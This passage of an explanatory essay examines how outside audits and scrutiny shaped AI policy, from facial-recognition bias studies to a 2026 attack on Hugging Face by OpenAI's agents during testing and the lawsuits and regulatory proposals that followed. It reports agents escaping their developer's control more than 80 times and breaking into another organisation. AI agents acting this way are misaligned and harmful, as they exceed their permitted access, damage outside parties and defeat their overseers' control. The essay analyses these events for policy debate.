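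All three products did best on men and worst on darker-skinned women. Microsoft's error rate was 0% for lighter-skinned men and 20.8% for darker-skinned women, while IBM's rates were 0.3% and 34.7%. A customer who saw only the overall error rates, which ranged from 6.3% to 12.1%, wouldn't have known that some people faced a much higher risk of error.

In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test a little over a year after the first study and added Amazon and Kairos, which that study hadn't named.

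| Company | Named in the first study | Errors on darker-skinned women, first test | Errors on darker-skinned women, second test | Errors overall, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |

The three named companies improved most on the group that the first study had highlighted, and did better in the second test than Amazon and Kairos, which it hadn't named. That is good evidence that public criticism made them act. The evidence would be stronger if Raji and Buolamwini had earlier results for Amazon and Kairos, which may also have been improving from a worse start. The named companies could also have prepared for a retest on the same photographs, so their gains might be smaller on other faces.

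In June 2020 IBM told Congress that it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon stopped police from using its software for a year and later extended the ban indefinitely. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to American police departments until there was a national law. Refusing to sell was a much bigger step than reducing errors, and the two studies may not have been the reason for it.

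But the companies acted within three weeks of a Minneapolis police officer murdering George Floyd, during nationwide protests against police racism. Amazon had spent much of the previous year disputing the findings of *Actionable Auditing*. The protests probably explain the timing, while the studies help explain why the companies chose this product, since critics had been citing the error rates in their campaigns against selling it to the police.

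Other critics thought the focus on error rates was a mistake. The programmer Nabil Hassein argued in *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (2017) that Black people had no reason to want the police to recognise them more accurately. IBM's response to *Gender Shades* supports part of this criticism, because the company paid too little attention to consent when it tried to make its software fairer. In 2019 it released a collection of about a million photographs from the website Flickr without asking the people in them.

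Still, the debate went beyond equal accuracy. Buolamwini asked Congress in 2019 to halt police use of the technology, and in 2022 Microsoft announced that it would stop offering software that guesses people's gender from their faces. Microsoft had nearly eliminated its errors in the 2018 retest, so accuracy alone can't explain that decision.

The companies' promises have not ended police use of facial recognition, and other firms went on selling it. In 2023 The Verge reported that IBM had won a British government contract that included a facial recognition system, though IBM said this was consistent with its promise. In January 2024 the US Justice Department listed an FBI project that used Amazon's software. A company can end a voluntary refusal whenever it chooses, and its refusal doesn't bind its competitors.

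### The attack on Hugging Face as a public controversy

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents drew in far more people than an ordinary safety evaluation does. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to OpenAI's later technical report. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. The victim had therefore made the attack public before any outside evaluator reported on it.

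The dates and the companies' own explanations suggest that several later events had causes other than the outside investigation, though many look like its results because they came after the attack.

| Event in 2026 | Connection with outside scrutiny |
|---|---|
| 18 August: OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks | Eight days before METR and Redwood Research published their investigation, so their report can't have prompted it |
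| September: OpenAI halts training for 11 days | A monitoring system inside OpenAI raised the alarm |
| September: reporters learn of a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several AI companies | Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed the attack |
| October: California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI | The state was investigating the attack |
| 30 November: Anthropic says it has delayed training its next model | Its chief executive says no incident prompted the delay |

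OpenAI might have acted in August partly because it knew outsiders were about to report. Only people inside the company could confirm this, and they would have reason to prefer a flattering account. The inquiry into OpenAI that Senator Josh Hawley opened in September is more clearly connected to the attack, because the attack was its subject.

METR and Redwood spent only a few days on site at OpenAI, studying the agents' behaviour, reasoning and cooperation. They told the public more than OpenAI could credibly have done alone. But explaining why the agents attacked doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have run the evaluation that way, or at all. Politicians and lawyers took up that larger question.

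### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), he calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment, without proper oversight, to test models it knew were dangerous.

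The state's two main claims are that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its work, in breach of California's unfair competition law, and that the company's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something that harms a community or a considerable number of people. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state argues that the potential harm to businesses, public bodies and internet users outweighs the social value of unsafe testing. A court could therefore consider whether the testing was worth the danger to people who had never agreed to it, which a capability test does not measure.

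Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The state names two OpenAI organisations, so if the court counted each of the 80 or so incidents in the complaint as one violation, they would owe about $400,000 between them. A penalty of that size would hardly affect OpenAI, but an order to change how it trains and tests models might have a significant effect.

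OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are the company's own reports and that nobody has confirmed them as 80 separate cyberattacks. Bonta also cites OpenAI's published research on how hard its models are to supervise. OpenAI replied to the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem and that the lawsuit appears to single the company out. No court has yet ruled on either claim.

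The suit brought a new party with real power into the debate. But its reliance on OpenAI's disclosures could lead other companies to disclose less. A legal duty to report serious incidents would reduce that risk, because a company couldn't protect itself by keeping quiet. OpenAI also reported the July attack to the EU's AI Office, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly suited to such incidents.

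A few days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits had gone further by suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX to halt AI development, according to the Russian trade publication Sostav. They argued that the companies can't adequately control what they build. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently and to pause advanced development until federal rules exist. By late November, both courts and legislators had been asked to stop or pause AI development, but neither had done so.

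### What Amodei proposed

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for American legislation on 30 November. The report by Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and the summary in Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) give the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or to use one internally, as well as before a public release. They would also have to disclose serious incidents.
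- Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure.
- Every frontier company would give embedded evaluators roughly the access of an employee.
- After a large jump in capability, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using the new model to improve the next one. A regulator could extend the wait.
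- The government could stop the training or release of models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in many areas, and would keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they follow the rules. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* that he would also have auditors stage cyberattacks to test how well companies protect their models from theft.

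The July attack can't explain all of this, because Amodei had already asked for compulsory outside tests and a government power to block models in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) covered on 10 June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reports that he compared the tests to the inspections aircraft must pass before they enter service, and cited the power of Anthropic's own Mythos model as a reason for them. The framework Anthropic published with the essay would have covered only the largest developers and required each to hire at least one independent evaluator.

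The November principles put more weight on what happens inside a company before release. MacCarthy and Beier (2026) had argued for this shift in October, in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, because the summer's attacks involved models that no customer could use. The attacks probably helped shift the debate this way. METR's November finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before also gave people a reason to discuss limiting the pace of AI development, although Amodei had written about pacing before METR published the finding.

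Anthropic has started to apply a weaker version of the waiting period to itself. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making the next one more capable. That is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei suggests for the law. The company has also delayed the start of its next large training run from November to January at the earliest, and is moving more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and related work. Deutscher reports that OpenAI has taken a similar step with its next flagship model.

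### The case that scrutiny widened the debate

The debate about frontier AI widened between June and December 2026, by the tests at the start of this section. Politicians and companies began to discuss harm from unreleased models. Both leading American developers had postponed work, so delays were no longer hypothetical. California, several nonprofits and members of Congress joined a debate that had largely been between companies and specialist evaluators.

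Embedded assessors could widen the debate further. An evaluator who sees a training run as it happens can raise a concern while the company can still stop. Amodei argues that without employee-like access for evaluators, the public will find it hard to trust what companies say about safety. He is right that people can't usefully debate a danger they don't know exists, so a dispute about access can lead to a wider debate.

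Assessors were not responsible for all of this growth, though. Hugging Face's disclosure started the controversy, and an election has made legislation more likely. Stanton reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January and that voters showed unhappiness about AI. The government had also restricted models without waiting for evaluators to find a fault in public. In June, before the attack, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, as Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) recount in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. It lifted the restriction within weeks, after informal talks.

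### The case that the argument moved to access

Much of the autumn's discussion was about the terms of evaluators' work, such as who could read internal messages, which employees an assessor could interview, and who could remove a paragraph from a report. These terms affect the quality of an assessment. But a member of the public could follow the whole dispute without hearing anyone discuss whether the next model should exist or what it would be for.

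Amodei's essay can support this reading too. He writes that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and that the question is how to build AI as well as whether to. Under his principles, a government could refuse a particular model, but he has already rejected a general halt by the time assessors begin work. Sanders and Casar would start from the opposite position. An evaluator embedded in a company can inform that disagreement but has no special authority to settle it.

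Some researchers expect the new checks to make risky work look acceptable. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that nobody can yet reliably judge how dangerous a future model will be, so case-by-case approval could give companies "a stamp of approval" while they carry on. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) quotes them alongside Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short to stop progress from speeding up dramatically. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025) argued more generally that companies can use evaluations and other safety practices to influence what regulators focus on.

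Focusing on frontier companies also leaves out many people. Ramzanali and Lenhart accept that these companies may need special rules, but point out that such rules won't deal with surveillance, the trade in personal data or the market power of large technology firms. Miriam Vogel, who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) that most people meet AI through banks, social media and other businesses that use it. An evaluator at Anthropic could do excellent work and never see how a bank uses Claude to decide on loans.

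The companies have commercial reasons to prefer some rules to others. In *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many safety concerns are sincere, but that OpenAI and Anthropic are also vulnerable to cheaper competitors whose models anyone can download. Rules that only rich companies can afford to follow might protect the two companies from these competitors. The income and spending thresholds in Anthropic's June framework partly answer this objection because they would exempt small developers, but they would not exempt a large competitor that gave its models away.

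### Evidence that would decide between them

The text of a bill will be more informative than another essay. In October someone leaked a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with a few congressional offices. According to Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, the bill would have overridden some state AI laws and limited the government's power to block models to cases of imminent catastrophic harm. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's work with the federal government, replied that the draft turned the June framework into legal language and left out some things the company would like to see in law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, answered that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, so the omissions matter.

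Bullock has suggested writing the strong bill that Amodei's essay describes and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports it, which is a fair test. Amodei says he will make such legislation a top priority. If Anthropic backs a bill with a real power to block internal training, and keeps backing it when a committee adds stricter terms, the essay will have widened the public's choices. If Anthropic instead spends its money on a bill that mainly guarantees access for evaluators, the critics will have been right.

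The assessors' first reports will provide a second kind of evidence. If an assessor raised a risk outside its original assignment, or described delay as an option, and the company had to answer in public, that would suggest outside scrutiny widens the debate. It would suggest the opposite if assessors only certified the claims the company chose and the models launched on schedule. One delayed launch would be weak evidence, because the companies have already delayed models without an assessor's report.

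Researchers could also measure the debate itself by comparing all the congressional hearings and bills on frontier AI from the six months before July 2026 with those from the six months after the assessors report. They would record which harms people raised, which options they considered and who spoke. The people doing the recording shouldn't know the dates, so that they can't favour either conclusion. To separate the effect of the assessors from that of the attack and the election, the researchers would need to check which testimony and bills relied on the assessors' findings. If witnesses and legislators used the findings mostly to ask for better access next time, the debate would have moved to access. If they used them to argue about whether a company should train or release a particular model, the access would have justified the months spent negotiating it.
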